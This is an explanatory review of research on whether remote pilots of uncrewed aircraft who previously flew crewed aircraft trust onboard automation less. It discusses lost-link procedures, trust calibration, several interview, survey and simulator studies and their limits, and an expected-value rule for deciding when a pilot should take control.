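# Trust in automation among crewed-aviation pilots who move to uncrewed aircraft

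## Remote pilots, automated aircraft and the meaning of trust

A remote pilot commands or supervises an uncrewed aircraft by radio from a control station, while automation on board does much of the flying. Some remote pilots used to fly crewed aircraft. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, want to know whether these pilots trust the automation less than colleagues who have only flown from the ground, and whether low trust leads pilots to take control when the automation would have flown better.

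The question matters most when something goes wrong. Designers give uncrewed aircraft contingency behaviour, which is how the aircraft responds to problems by itself, such as abandoning a landing and trying again, or flying to a set point after losing radio contact. A remote pilot who sees a fault develop can often either leave the aircraft to this programming or step in, and either choice can lead to the loss of the aircraft.

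Pilots have had some reason to be wary of uncrewed aircraft. Alan Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at NASA's Ames centre, reports in his survey *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that in 2015 the US Air Force lost its MQ-9 Reapers in accidents at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, against 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. He attributes the gap partly to uncertificated components and a lack of backup systems, and partly to designers who gave too little thought to the pilot. The record has improved since. In 2021 an Air Force major, quoted in Holloman Air Force Base's *Untethered MQ-9 from Creech lands at Holloman*, described the Reaper's accident rate as the lowest in the combat air forces, but gave no figure. Pilots who formed their opinion of these aircraft in the early years may now have an outdated view of them.

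### What a remote pilot does

Radio delay affects much of a remote pilot's job. According to Hobbs, a command sent through a nearby ground antenna takes about a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft, and the pilot may wait as long again to see the response on a display. Through a satellite, the round trip can take a second or more. Even delays of less than a tenth of a second can disrupt tasks that need continuous manual correction. An aircraft that needed constant stick movements to stay stable would be hard to fly by satellite and would become unstable if the link was interrupted. Nearly all uncrewed aircraft therefore carry automation that keeps them flying between commands, and the pilot acts as a supervisor who sets up the automation, watches it and changes its instructions.

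A supervising remote pilot still talks to air traffic control, keeps clear of other aircraft, monitors the strength of the radio link and may hand the aircraft over to another control station in mid-flight. "Taking control" may mean only sending a different instruction. One remote pilot in a focus group that Hobbs draws on had put an aircraft into a holding pattern and watched it turn the wrong way. The pilot overrode it and commanded the hold again, but the aircraft made the same wrong turn and needed a second correction. These interventions were apparently useful, even though nobody directly moved a control surface.

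How much hand-flying remains depends on the aircraft. According to Forces News, the Reaper's pilot controls the aircraft and runs the mission, while the other crew member operates the sensors and guides the weapons. The pilot's station resembles a cockpit. "There's a stick, there's a throttle," a Reaper airman named Beach said in an account from the National Guard, adding that a human drives every turn, climb and change of speed. That fairly describes who gives the orders, but the pilot does not balance the aircraft by hand through a satellite link with a second's delay.

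Manual control mattered most during landing. For years the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft, including the Reaper and the older Predator, needed a satellite link for the mission and a direct line-of-sight link, used by a crew at the airfield, for take-off and landing. The pilot at the airfield flew by hand, judging the approach from a camera picture and instruments. This began to change in 2021, when a Reaper flown from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada landed at Holloman in New Mexico without a line-of-sight pilot. Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* records that an Air Force test squadron judged the Reaper's automatic take-off and landing ready for use that July, which let crews divert to airfields without their own landing crews. The US Army had wanted more autonomy from its own aircraft in the same family. FlightGlobal reported automatic take-offs and landings by the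 Sky Warrior, built by the Predator's manufacturer, as a step towards meeting an Army requirement.

Operators of Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance aircraft, cannot fly it with stick and rudder. The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* explains that they select waypoints on a map display and the aircraft flies itself towards them. An automatic system handles take-off and landing. The official inquiry into one loss, the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), still calls one crew member the handling pilot, alongside a payload operator. A Watchkeeper pilot who dislikes what the aircraft is doing can send it a new command or shut something down, but cannot take over and fly the approach by hand.

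Watchkeeper was complex to operate despite having fewer controls. Janes reported that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence for placing "a disproportionate level of complexity" on those who fly it. Some civil operators split the two styles of control between people. *PW Orca* (2025), from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a flight that one remote pilot ran from a computer some miles away, while a safety pilot at the landing site held a controller they could use to take over manually or end the flight.

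### A lost link from start to finish

The most common textbook fault is the lost link, in which the radio connection between pilot and aircraft fails and the pilot can no longer intervene. Hobbs divides the event into three stages.

In the first, the link is lost but the aircraft continues to follow the last command it received. Many outages last only milliseconds, and an aircraft that turned for home at each one would never finish a job, so an onboard timer measures the outage and waits for a preset interval before the aircraft responds. Near an airport, that interval may be a few seconds, but elsewhere the aircraft may safely continue for much longer. A long wait can also be dangerous, because any command could be the last one received. If the pilot briefly turns the aircraft towards rising ground and the link drops before the pilot can turn it back, the aircraft keeps heading towards that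 ground.

Pilots sometimes adjust this stage to suit themselves. One told researchers that an aircraft kept losing the link, turning back, regaining the link and resuming its task, which burned fuel. The pilot set the timer to run for almost the whole mission to keep the aircraft from turning back.

The second stage starts when the timer runs out. The aircraft begins its lost-link procedure, which may be a simple climb to regain the signal or a longer route to a chosen position. The pilot must have set a sensible procedure beforehand and updated it as needed, as often as every ten minutes on some flights. One crew left an old procedure in place, and for part of the flight a lost link would have sent the aircraft into terrain on the way to its next waypoint. The next crew caught the mistake at handover. While the link is down, the pilot can do very little to control the aircraft. The voice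 radio usually runs through the same link, so the pilot has to telephone air traffic control, and one crew discovered only then that they did not have the number. The pilot can still check the ground equipment, where a wrong frequency, a loose cable or a locked screen can cause the loss.

In the third stage, the link returns. The pilot first has to make sure that any controls moved during the gap won't jolt the aircraft when it starts receiving commands again, then decide whether the original plan still makes sense given the aircraft's position.

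Hobbs compares the whole procedure to a diversion or a go-around in a crewed aircraft, which is unusual but not an emergency. By contrast, after a serious fault on board, such as engine failure, the remote pilot may try for a suitable airfield, land or ditch elsewhere under control, open a parachute, or activate a flight termination system that brings the aircraft down to a controlled impact. Crewed aircraft have no real equivalent to that last option. With nobody on board, the people at risk are on the ground and in other aircraft, so deliberately crashing in an empty place can be the right decision. NASA identified more than 280 emergency landing or crash sites in advance for its Ikhana aircraft's wildfire flights in 2007. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A 04-26* describes a more recent British case, in which a navigation fault took a test aircraft outside its permitted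 area over Salisbury Plain in December 2025. The flight was deliberately terminated after confirmation that the ground below was safe.

### Who becomes a remote pilot

Remote pilots come from several backgrounds. Some transfer from crewed aircraft, with a licence or military wings and years of experience flying with a view out of the window. Others have trained only on uncrewed aircraft and regard remote flying as ordinary flying. Armies also use soldiers who have never been aircrew. The Register reports that Watchkeeper WK043 crashed in March 2017 while a soldier was learning to pilot it, and that a unit of 47 Regiment Royal Artillery operated the type from the same Welsh airfield later that year.

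It is unclear whether experience in crewed aircraft gives remote pilots an advantage. Hobbs thinks it probably gives them insights or attitudes that help safety, but he cites no test of this. SAE, the engineering standards body, however, assumed in its 2011 training recommendations that remote pilots would not need crewed experience. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review of research on remote pilots' skills, warns that regulators who simply adapt the crewed syllabus may miss the distinctive features of remote piloting, including the reliance on second-hand sensory information.

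The same review describes an experiment by McKinley and colleagues that compared experienced pilots, experienced video gamers and a control group, with ten people in each. The pilots landed a simulated drone no better than the gamers did, and the gamers beat both other groups at a war game that demanded quick responses to several threats. The groups were small, and landing a drone is a different skill from judging when to leave automation alone. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that manual flying skills transfer fully from the cockpit to drones.

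The different routes into remote piloting also make it hard to compare pilots. Reaper pilots who came from crewed aircraft differ from soldiers who fly Watchkeeper in background, but also in aircraft, service, training and whether they have a control stick. Any of these could explain a difference in how often the two groups intervene.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trusting a machine from relying on it, although the two mean nearly the same in everyday speech. They mostly follow *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, in which the pilot leaves the task to the automation.

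An operator's beliefs about automation shape their attitude towards it, and that attitude shapes their intention to use it. They act on the intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether operators use automation.

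Pilots can also rely on automation they don't trust. A remote pilot might think an aircraft's lost-link procedure is badly designed and expect it to take a poor route home. If the link fails, the aircraft flies that procedure anyway, and the pilot depends on it completely because he or she can't send commands. An observer who measured trust by counting interventions would wrongly record this pilot as fully trusting. To a lesser extent, the same problem arises with any aircraft whose control station gives the pilot few ways to intervene.

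A person's trust in a particular system comes partly from sources outside that system. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments and sorted the influences on trust into three layers: dispositional trust, which belongs to the person; situational trust, which depends on the circumstances; and learned trust, which comes from experience with automation. Propensity to trust, a person's general readiness to trust a system before knowing anything about it, is the first of these. *More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust in a service robot, uses Hoff and Bashir's definition of propensity as an overall tendency to trust that does not depend on context or on any specific system.

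*Remotely seeing is believing* (2026) describes dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust, as persistent but open to influence from long experience, so years in a cockpit could raise or lower it. People with a high propensity to trust are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting to what a system can do.

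Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of how far a given system, or kind of system, deserves trust. In *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, an interview study of drone operators, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues draw on earlier work to distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the machine that an engineer can try to measure, from trust, which is a human judgement. Perceived trustworthiness sits between the two. *Trusting Robocop*, a study of trust in an autonomous robot, likewise separates beliefs about trustworthiness from the intention to rely and from reliance itself. It reports that propensity to trust matters most when people have little else to go on. Pilots who have just transferred to uncrewed aircraft are in roughly that position on their first day at a control station.

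Lee and See group the evidence people use to judge automation under performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A pilot might have seen an automatic landing system succeed fifty times and still not know what makes it abandon an approach. Trust based on performance alone tends to be fragile, and an odd manoeuvre that would not trouble someone who knew the system's logic could shake it.

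Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Lee and See show it on a graph, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, and points above it represent overtrust while points below it represent distrust. Trust can also be too coarse, which Lee and See describe in two ways. If a pilot's trust barely changes between a very good system and a mediocre one, it has poor resolution. If a pilot sees the automatic landing system fail and then also doubts the lost-link procedure, though the two may have nothing in common, the pilot's trust has low functional specificity because it applies to the whole aircraft rather than to its parts. Trust in contingency behaviour is hard to calibrate because a pilot may rarely see it in action and so has few chances to learn how good it is.

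Poorly calibrated trust can lead to either of two errors named by Parasuraman and Riley (1997). One is misuse, or overreliance on automation, which can show up as a failure to monitor it. On 29 December 1972, the three-man crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, approaching Miami, levelled off at 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and turned their attention to a landing-gear light that had not come on. *Learning by Deadly Example* (Shift Magazine, 2021) recounts that six minutes passed before they realised that something had happened to their altitude. The airliner crashed in the Everglades.

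Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. In one case of disuse, a Watchkeeper pilot cut the engine 12 metres above the ground during an automatic go-around. The inquiry found that the aircraft would have completed the manoeuvre, according to Forces News. The term "disuse" describes the pilot's action but does not explain it. Distrust is one possible reason, but a pilot might also cut the engine after misreading a display or without knowing that the aircraft had begun to go around.

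## Whether crewed-flight experience lowers trust

Ben Grindley, a human-factors researcher at the University of Southampton, has led two studies, one using interviews and the other a questionnaire, that bear directly on whether cockpit experience makes remote pilots trust automation less. His teams found signs of lower trust in both, but they collected only pilots' recollections and opinions and did not observe anyone supervising an aircraft.

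### Nine remote pilots and their interventions

Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding automation surprise*, interviewed nine remote pilots, five serving in the Royal Air Force and four flying for commercial organisations. All nine had flown fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft beyond their line of sight. They had between 100 and 1,000 hours on medium or large uncrewed aircraft, with an average of 527.

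Six of the nine had also flown crewed aeroplanes and one had flown crewed helicopters. One person may have done both, so only two or three had no cockpit experience, which leaves almost no comparison group. Those with crewed experience averaged 302 hours, with a range of 55 to 1,500, but the one pilot with 1,500 hours raises that average considerably. The rest must have averaged roughly 100 hours or less, so most of the "crewed" pilots in this study had only modest cockpit experience.

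Each pilot described one event in which they had stepped in during highly automated flight and one in which the system had started the intervention, either by acting or by indicating that the crew needed to act. The interviewers used a long set of prompts about what the pilot knew, did and saw, with extra questions about trust. Parnell and colleagues had developed this version of the method in interviews with six drone operators, which also suggested that past experience influences trust.

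Few of the interventions that pilots began had much to do with distrust. Pilots stepped in three times to avoid bad weather, once to avoid other airspace users, and twice to correct a mistake in entering a command. Only the other three interventions dealt with a developing fault that the system had not yet reported. Nearly all the events that the system began were equipment failures. Four involved the air-data sensors, which measure things like airspeed, and one each involved a generator, an engine, a battery sensor, a communications link and the inertial unit, which senses the aircraft's motion.

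The interviewers asked for events that did not end in a crash or another bad outcome. The sample therefore left out any intervention that destroyed an aircraft, and any case where a pilot lost an aircraft by trusting the automation.

One researcher sorted passages from the interview transcripts into a long list of categories, and a second independently sorted about a tenth of the passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.51, where zero means agreement no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. This conventionally counts as moderate, and long category lists tend to lower kappa. It is good enough to support a description of what pilots talked about, but gives little support to fine distinctions between similar categories.

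Grindley and colleagues report that some participants, "particularly those from crewed flight backgrounds", did not trust the aircraft to look after itself and continue as planned when something went wrong, so they felt they had to intervene. This is the most important finding here, and kappa has no bearing on it either. Pilots with crewed experience also seemed warier of their displays. One complained that information reached the screen through a series of computers, conversions and operating systems, whereas in a crewed aircraft it only had to travel from the back to the front. The researchers don't say how many pilots from each background held these views.

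The interview study also concludes that participants trusted their current uncrewed aircraft less than the crewed aircraft they had flown before. This compares each pilot's trust in two aircraft. A pilot who has flown both may trust the uncrewed one less because it breaks down more often, and the Reaper's early accident record would have been a good reason to. Whether people with cockpit experience trust a given uncrewed aircraft less than people without it is a separate question, and the only evidence on it from the interviews is the word "particularly" and two or three pilots for contrast.

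Much in the interviews counts against the idea that crewed-flight experience lowers trust. One pilot had been quite content to let a protection feature work instead of panicking and taking back control. Several said they had to leave the automation in control because they could not fly the aircraft by hand. The factor mentioned most often alongside low trust was not knowing enough about how the automation worked, which could affect a newcomer from any background. Grindley and colleagues call their evidence on crewed experience "anecdotal". They recommend further research into it, and into whether the personality traits that draw people to crewed flying also affect their trust in uncrewed aircraft.

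### A survey of 38 operators

In a larger follow-up, *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 operators of uncrewed aircraft online and compared those with at least 100 hours of crewed flying to those with less. All of them completed one questionnaire on their propensity to trust automation in general and another on how trustworthy they considered uncrewed aircraft systems.

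The two groups did not differ in propensity to trust. The group with 100 hours or more, however, rated uncrewed systems significantly less trustworthy.

If both results hold up, these pilots think less of uncrewed aircraft in particular but have no general objection to machines. That fits a widely used model of trust by Mayer and colleagues, which *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, a paper on trust in automated vehicles, summarises. In that model, trust depends partly on a person's general willingness to trust and partly on how able, well-meaning and principled the other party seems. Two people who are equally willing to trust can judge the same aircraft differently if they know different things about it or hold it to different standards.

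Cockpit experience could lower trust by teaching pilots what can go wrong and giving them a stricter standard for judging an aircraft. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a paper on automation for spacecraft, notes that people may initially trust an automated system less if they are expert in the task it has taken over. The same may apply to pilots when the task is flying. A pilot who has flown many approaches by hand has seen many ways for an approach to go wrong, and may look for signs of them in an automatic landing that a colleague without that experience would count as a success. A pilot may also compare the uncrewed aircraft with a certificated crewed one that has duplicated systems. This is a plausible reading of the survey, but nobody has tested it.

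Grindley and colleagues also used regression, which estimates how well some scores predict another. Scores on three parts of the propensity questionnaire, covering competence, benevolence and integrity, predicted how trustworthy people considered uncrewed systems. So general attitudes do influence opinions of these aircraft, though they don't seem to explain the gap between the groups. Some of that link may come from the method, because the same people answered both questionnaires in one survey, and someone who gives generous scores on one set of questions will often do so on a similar set.

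Thirty-eight people is a small sample for this kind of comparison. Even if they had split evenly into two groups of 19, a standard test would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap was about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which psychologists regard as large. An uneven split would make the test weaker still. The test could easily have missed a moderate difference in propensity, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that the groups were the same. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the differences that do reach significance, so the difference in perceived trustworthiness may be smaller than it looked.

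A significant gap in perceived trustworthiness and a nonsignificant one in propensity to trust do not establish that cockpit experience affects only perceived trustworthiness. The two gaps might be similar in size, with one just reaching the significance threshold and the other just missing it. Showing that they differ would require testing one directly against the other.

The 100-hour cutoff is also crude. It groups a weekend flyer with 110 hours with a retired airline captain, and someone with 95 hours with someone who has never flown. Several of the pilots Grindley's team had interviewed as coming from crewed backgrounds would probably have been classed as having "limited experience".

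### What a low rating leaves open

Pilots over-intervene when they take control even though leaving the aircraft alone had the better expected outcome. A questionnaire about trustworthiness can't detect this because it doesn't record whether pilots took control or how the aircraft would probably have performed without them.

Low trust does not necessarily lead to intervention. In comments that Flight Safety Foundation (2010) collected from airline pilots, one wrote, "I use automation but I don't trust it," and another treated it like a student pilot. They distrusted it deliberately, to keep their attention on what it was doing. A remote pilot with the same attitude might give an aircraft a poor rating, watch it closely and hardly ever interfere. But another airline pilot in the collection very seldom let the automation fly the approach. Judging by their comments, both kinds of pilot would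 probably score low on a trust questionnaire.

Researchers in other fields have compared trust ratings with behaviour. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied experienced railway signallers, who supervise automation that sets routes for trains. Observers spent 90 minutes with signallers at four centres, sorted their activities into five categories, and compared the results with a trust questionnaire. The signallers worked in clearly different ways even when conditions at their workstations were very similar, and groups that intervened more or less often differed on some aspects of trust. Trust and intervention can therefore be related in real work, but it is harder to establish which influences the other, since a signaller might intervene because of low trust or might have lost trust after having to intervene so often.

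An experiment can measure over-intervention more directly, because the experimenter sets how reliable the automation is. A team at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory gave 17 military aviators a task with automation that was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The researchers recorded how long the aviators left it on, how often they chose to use it, and how often they used it when prompted. In this task, a 10 per cent increase in use went with a gain of 1.06 points in score, so leaving the automation off meant losing points. The aviators' general trust in automation also predicted their trust in this system, much as in Grindley's survey. A similar experiment with remote pilots from different backgrounds would show whether those with cockpit experience lost more points by taking control.

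Miscalibration is also hard to detect from ratings alone. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observes that researchers only sometimes treat trustworthiness as objectively measurable (Sheridan, 2019, *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*). Grindley's questionnaire measures opinions of trustworthiness. Suppose an automatic landing system fails on one approach in 500, and one pilot rates it four out of seven while another rates it six. Neither score is wrong, because the points on the scale don't correspond to failure rates.

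If both groups in the survey had rated the same aircraft in the same conditions, the gap between their ratings would suggest that one group trusted it too much or too little, but not which group. Given the Reaper's early accident record, the sceptics with cockpit experience would look well calibrated and their colleagues too trusting. For a more reliable aircraft, the sceptics could be too distrustful and their colleagues well calibrated. If the two groups mostly flew different aircraft, both could have been right.

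### Professional pilots who rely on automation more

Research on pilots in crewed aircraft gives little reason to expect them to distrust automation. According to Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, Victor Riley tested when 30 students and 34 professional pilots chose to use automation. The pilots used it more than the students did, but both groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed. How much a person used it depended heavily on individual traits.

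Riley's professional pilots used the automation more than the students did, which suggests that flying for a living does not make people reluctant to hand over to a machine. Their reactions to changes in reliability also gave no sign that experience had made them stubbornly trusting or distrustful. However, these pilots had not moved from a cockpit to a control station, and they may have used the automation more because they work with it every day. Individual traits matter more for predicting what a particular remote pilot will do. Parasuraman and Riley later listed large individual differences among the reasons why automation use is hard to predict, and even a real difference between group averages may not help much in predicting one pilot's behavior.

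Airline pilots seem to grow more comfortable with automation as they use it. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward found this in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, a survey that asked Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline 16 questions about their automatic flight systems. The answers closely resembled those Earl Wiener had collected about a decade earlier from pilots of the same aircraft at a different airline. Selection could explain some of this, since a pilot who hated the automation might have moved to an older type. But the finding suggests a problem with using crewed hours to measure experience. A thousand hours supervising an airliner's autopilot and a thousand hours hand-flying a light aircraft might have opposite effects on a person's trust, yet Grindley's survey would count them as the same.

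Regulators have often worried that pilots rely too much on automation. *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, warned that airline crews were relying more on automation and might no longer have the skills to react properly when it failed. It also warned that crews could come to accept whatever the aircraft was doing without monitoring it well enough. Bender (2025) similarly warns that autopilots and flight management systems, the computers that handle navigation and aircraft performance, can make pilots complacent.

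The airline evidence rules out the simple explanation that time in a cockpit teaches people to distrust automation, but it does not contradict the survey of remote pilots outright. A captain may rely heavily on an airliner's autopilot after years of seeing it work, with the instruments and a second pilot close at hand, and still have doubts about an unfamiliar aircraft controlled over a radio link.

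### Pilots and non-pilots on simulated flights

Jacqueline Wheatcroft, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, and her colleagues came close to testing the choice that remote pilots face. For *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017), they recruited 15 professional pilots, 15 private pilots, 15 video-game players and a control group of 15 people who neither flew nor played. Participants watched a 33-minute recording of a simulated uncrewed cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The screen showed a forward camera view, a moving map, six standard flight instruments and a panel of information about the aircraft.

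The recording paused for 21 events, with one each of low, medium and high danger in every phase of the flight from taxiing to landing. Participants had 45 seconds to pick one of three responses and then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They could always leave the aircraft to its automation or take over by hand. Two experienced pilots of uncrewed aircraft had decided in advance which response was best for each event.

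Professional pilots were the most confident, averaging 8.6 out of 10 across decisions. Gamers averaged 8.2, private pilots 7.6 and the control group 7.0. Only the professionals and gamers were significantly more confident than the control group. The four groups made about equally good decisions. On average, professionals chose the best answer 15.7 times out of 21 and the control group 13.5 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

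Wheatcroft and colleagues also analysed confidence in "manual" and "automatic" decisions separately. Professional pilots were more confident than the control group in manual decisions, whether the danger was low or high, and in automatic decisions when the danger was low. Professionals and gamers did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The professionals were fairly confident in both kinds of decision, whereas a particular distrust of automation should have made them confident in taking over but not in leaving the aircraft alone.

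The paper also states that everyone was far more confident when leaving the aircraft to its automation, with an average score of 38.3 against 16.3 for manual decisions. This comparison is probably invalid because the scores are totals that seem to cover different numbers of events. In nearly every group, the manual and automatic totals add up to the group's total for all seven events at the same level of danger. With a maximum of 10 points per decision, the figures fit two manual events and five automatic ones at each level. Dividing by those numbers removes most of the difference. The table below shows this calculation for the seven high-danger events.

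| Group | Average age | Best answers out of 21 | Confidence per manual decision, high danger | Confidence per automatic decision, high danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional pilots | 46.0 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Private pilots | 45.1 | 15.2 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Video-game players | 21.7 | 14.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Control group | 39.4 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

On these figures, the professionals were slightly more confident in their manual decisions than in their automatic ones when the danger was high, and no other group was. This is weak evidence of a bias towards taking control, because the two kinds of decision involved different events, which may have differed in difficulty, and the researchers did not test the gap. At low danger, the gap in favour of manual decisions was slightly larger among the gamers than among the professionals.

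A deeper problem is that the manual and automatic scores may not show how confident people were when they chose to intervene, because the totals suggest that the scores come from a fixed set of events. The paper also does not report how often each group took over. The study's design could have shown whether pilots intervene more than gamers, and whether they do so when the experts would have left the aircraft alone, but Wheatcroft's team published average confidence and accuracy instead.

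Gamers may be better than professional pilots at knowing when they are right. In high-danger decisions, the correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy averaged 0.27 among gamers and 0.04 among professionals, so a professional's confidence was almost no guide to whether the decision was right. However, this difference was not statistically significant either, and with seven decisions per person the correlations are bound to be noisy.

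In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, Williams (2012), of the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared how 16 pilots and 16 people who had never flown dealt with faults during a simulated flight. The pilots had between 73 and 3,000 flight hours, and none of the participants had experience with uncrewed aircraft. Half of the participants steered the aircraft by clicking new headings and altitudes, and the other half watched it follow a programmed route. During a flight of about 40 minutes, Williams introduced four failures of either the engine or the heading control, and participants had to press a recovery button.

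Pilots and non-pilots did not differ significantly in how they responded to engine failures. In the manual condition, pilots kept closer to the planned route than non-pilots, which Williams had not expected. The experiment measured alertness more than trust, because pressing the button was always correct. Participants never had to decide whether the aircraft would do better without their intervention, so the experiment could not distinguish a pilot who was too eager to step in from one who was vigilant.

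Two other studies are only loosely relevant. Niichel (2019), in *Exploring the Effects of Experience on Drone Piloting*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, analysed answers from 187 people recruited online. Trust in drones did not vary with familiarity with flying them, which accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in trust scores. But 142 of the respondents had flown a drone at most twice, and only four often flew one professionally. The questions were about small drones without autonomy. The thesis gives some reason to doubt that casual drone flying changes trust much, but Niichel did not measure crewed-flight experience, so the results do not show whether it affects trust.

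*Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace* reports 52 student pilots' ratings of how willing they would be to fly near uncrewed aircraft. Their willingness did not differ significantly with their level of pilot qualification, or with whether the other aircraft had a remote pilot or flew entirely by itself. However, being willing to fly near an uncrewed aircraft is very different from trusting one that you command.

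### Other explanations for the gap

Even if the gap in Grindley's survey is real, and operators with 100 hours of crewed flying do consider uncrewed aircraft less trustworthy, something other than the flying could have caused it. People do not become pilots at random, so those who do may already have differed from other operators before they flew.

The explanation researchers raise most often is self-selection, meaning that people who become pilots may have differed from other people before they learned to fly. In Wheatcroft's study, professional pilots averaged 15.4 on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset, while the control group averaged 23.2. Across all 60 participants, people with higher neuroticism were less confident in their decisions (a correlation of −0.42), and more conscientious people were more confident (0.37). Comparing the two groups therefore cannot separate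 the effects of temperament from those of training. Williams likewise could not tell whether the pilots in that experiment flew more accurately because of their experience or their personality.

The survey offers mild evidence against one version of this explanation, that crewed flying attracts people who distrust machines in general. The group with more crewed hours did not score lower on propensity to trust, but the sample was only 38 people. Other kinds of selection remain possible. Some people may have nothing against automation but have become pilots because they love being in control. Some pilots may also have moved to uncrewed aircraft reluctantly and rated the new aircraft lower for reasons unrelated to its reliability.

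Age could also explain differences in trust, since building up hours in crewed aircraft takes time. Wheatcroft's professional pilots were on average 24 years older than the gamers. But the private pilots were almost exactly as old as the professionals and significantly less confident than them in manual decisions at both low and high danger, which age alone can't explain. It is also unclear whether trust rises or falls with age. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers*, a study of partly automated cars, cites research in which trust in automated cars fell with age, rose with age or showed no significant link to it. Older remote pilots may still differ from younger ones because they trained when cockpits had less automation, and a survey could not easily separate this from the effect of the flying itself.

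Neither the interviews nor the survey's main comparison separates military service from crewed flying. Five of Grindley's nine interviewees were serving in the RAF and others had served before, and the researchers warn that their experience may not represent other operators. If air forces teach the pilots of their crewed aircraft to act decisively when something looks wrong, the effect of that training could be mistaken for an effect of cockpit experience. Military training also drills people in following set procedures, which might instead make them more willing to let a programmed response run.

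Lower trust could also reflect less experience at the control station. A pilot who spent ten years in a cockpit may have had fewer years to get used to uncrewed aircraft than a colleague of the same age who started on the ground. If people grow more comfortable with a particular kind of automation as they use it, as the airline pilots did, pilots with more crewed hours could trust it less simply because they are newer to the job. The gap should then shrink with time, whereas it should persist if cockpit training has a lasting effect.

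The type of aircraft may be the hardest of these to rule out. More than half of Grindley's interviews were with RAF Reaper crews, who, unlike Watchkeeper pilots, can take manual control when they have doubts. Aircraft also differ in how often they fail and how clearly they show what they are doing, so two groups that fly different types may have different opinions of their aircraft regardless of background.

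From early on, pilots' backgrounds in the American services differed with the type of uncrewed aircraft they flew. Williams describes a review by Tvaryanas and colleagues (2005) that linked 26.5 per cent of the Predator accidents they examined to problems with instruments and sensory feedback. Such problems were less apparent in accidents to other uncrewed aircraft. The reviewers speculated that Air Force pilots noticed the missing information because they had more experience in crewed aircraft, which the other services did not require. But the Air Force pilots were also the ones flying the Predator, so the difference may instead have come from a worse control station. A better comparison would record when pilots take over from the automation, using pilots who fly the same aircraft for the same organisation and have similar hours at the control station, but only some of whom have flown crewed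 aircraft.

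## How a pilot decides whether to take control

Whether a pilot steps in too often depends on what the aircraft would probably have done alone. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to compare a person with a machine using expected value, the average result of a choice when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. An analyst needs to know how often the person and the automation each miss real failures, how often each reacts to a failure that isn't there, how much right and wrong responses help or harm, and how common failures are.

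When failures are rare, a pilot may take control more often for false alarms than for real failures. Suppose a real failure occurs on one flight in 1,000, and a pilot mistakenly perceives a failure on one flight in 100. Over 1,000 flights, the pilot will react to about ten false alarms and, on average, at most one real failure. If taking over carries its own risk, those ten unnecessary takeovers could do more harm than responding to the real failure prevents.

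### The expected-value rule

A remote pilot who already knows that something is wrong faces a simpler choice. A simplified version of Sheridan and Parasuraman's approach needs only four quantities:

- a is the chance that the aircraft recovers by itself.
- h is the chance that it survives if the pilot takes over.
- L is the loss from a crash.
- C is the cost of intervening, such as an abandoned task or attention diverted from another problem.

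If the pilot leaves the aircraft alone, the expected loss is (1 − a)L. If the pilot takes over, it is (1 − h)L + C. Taking over is the better choice when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

(h − a)L > C

If a crash would cost £10 million and an intervention would cost £100,000 in lost work, the pilot should take over only if doing so raises the aircraft's chance of survival by more than one percentage point. A crash usually costs far more than an intervention, so in most serious faults the choice depends mainly on whether the aircraft is more likely to survive under the pilot's control (h) than under the automation's (a).

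The rule assumes that a crash is equally bad whoever is in control, but a pilot may be able to steer a failing aircraft away from houses. The two choices then need separate values of L, and it can be right to take over even if that makes losing the aircraft more likely.

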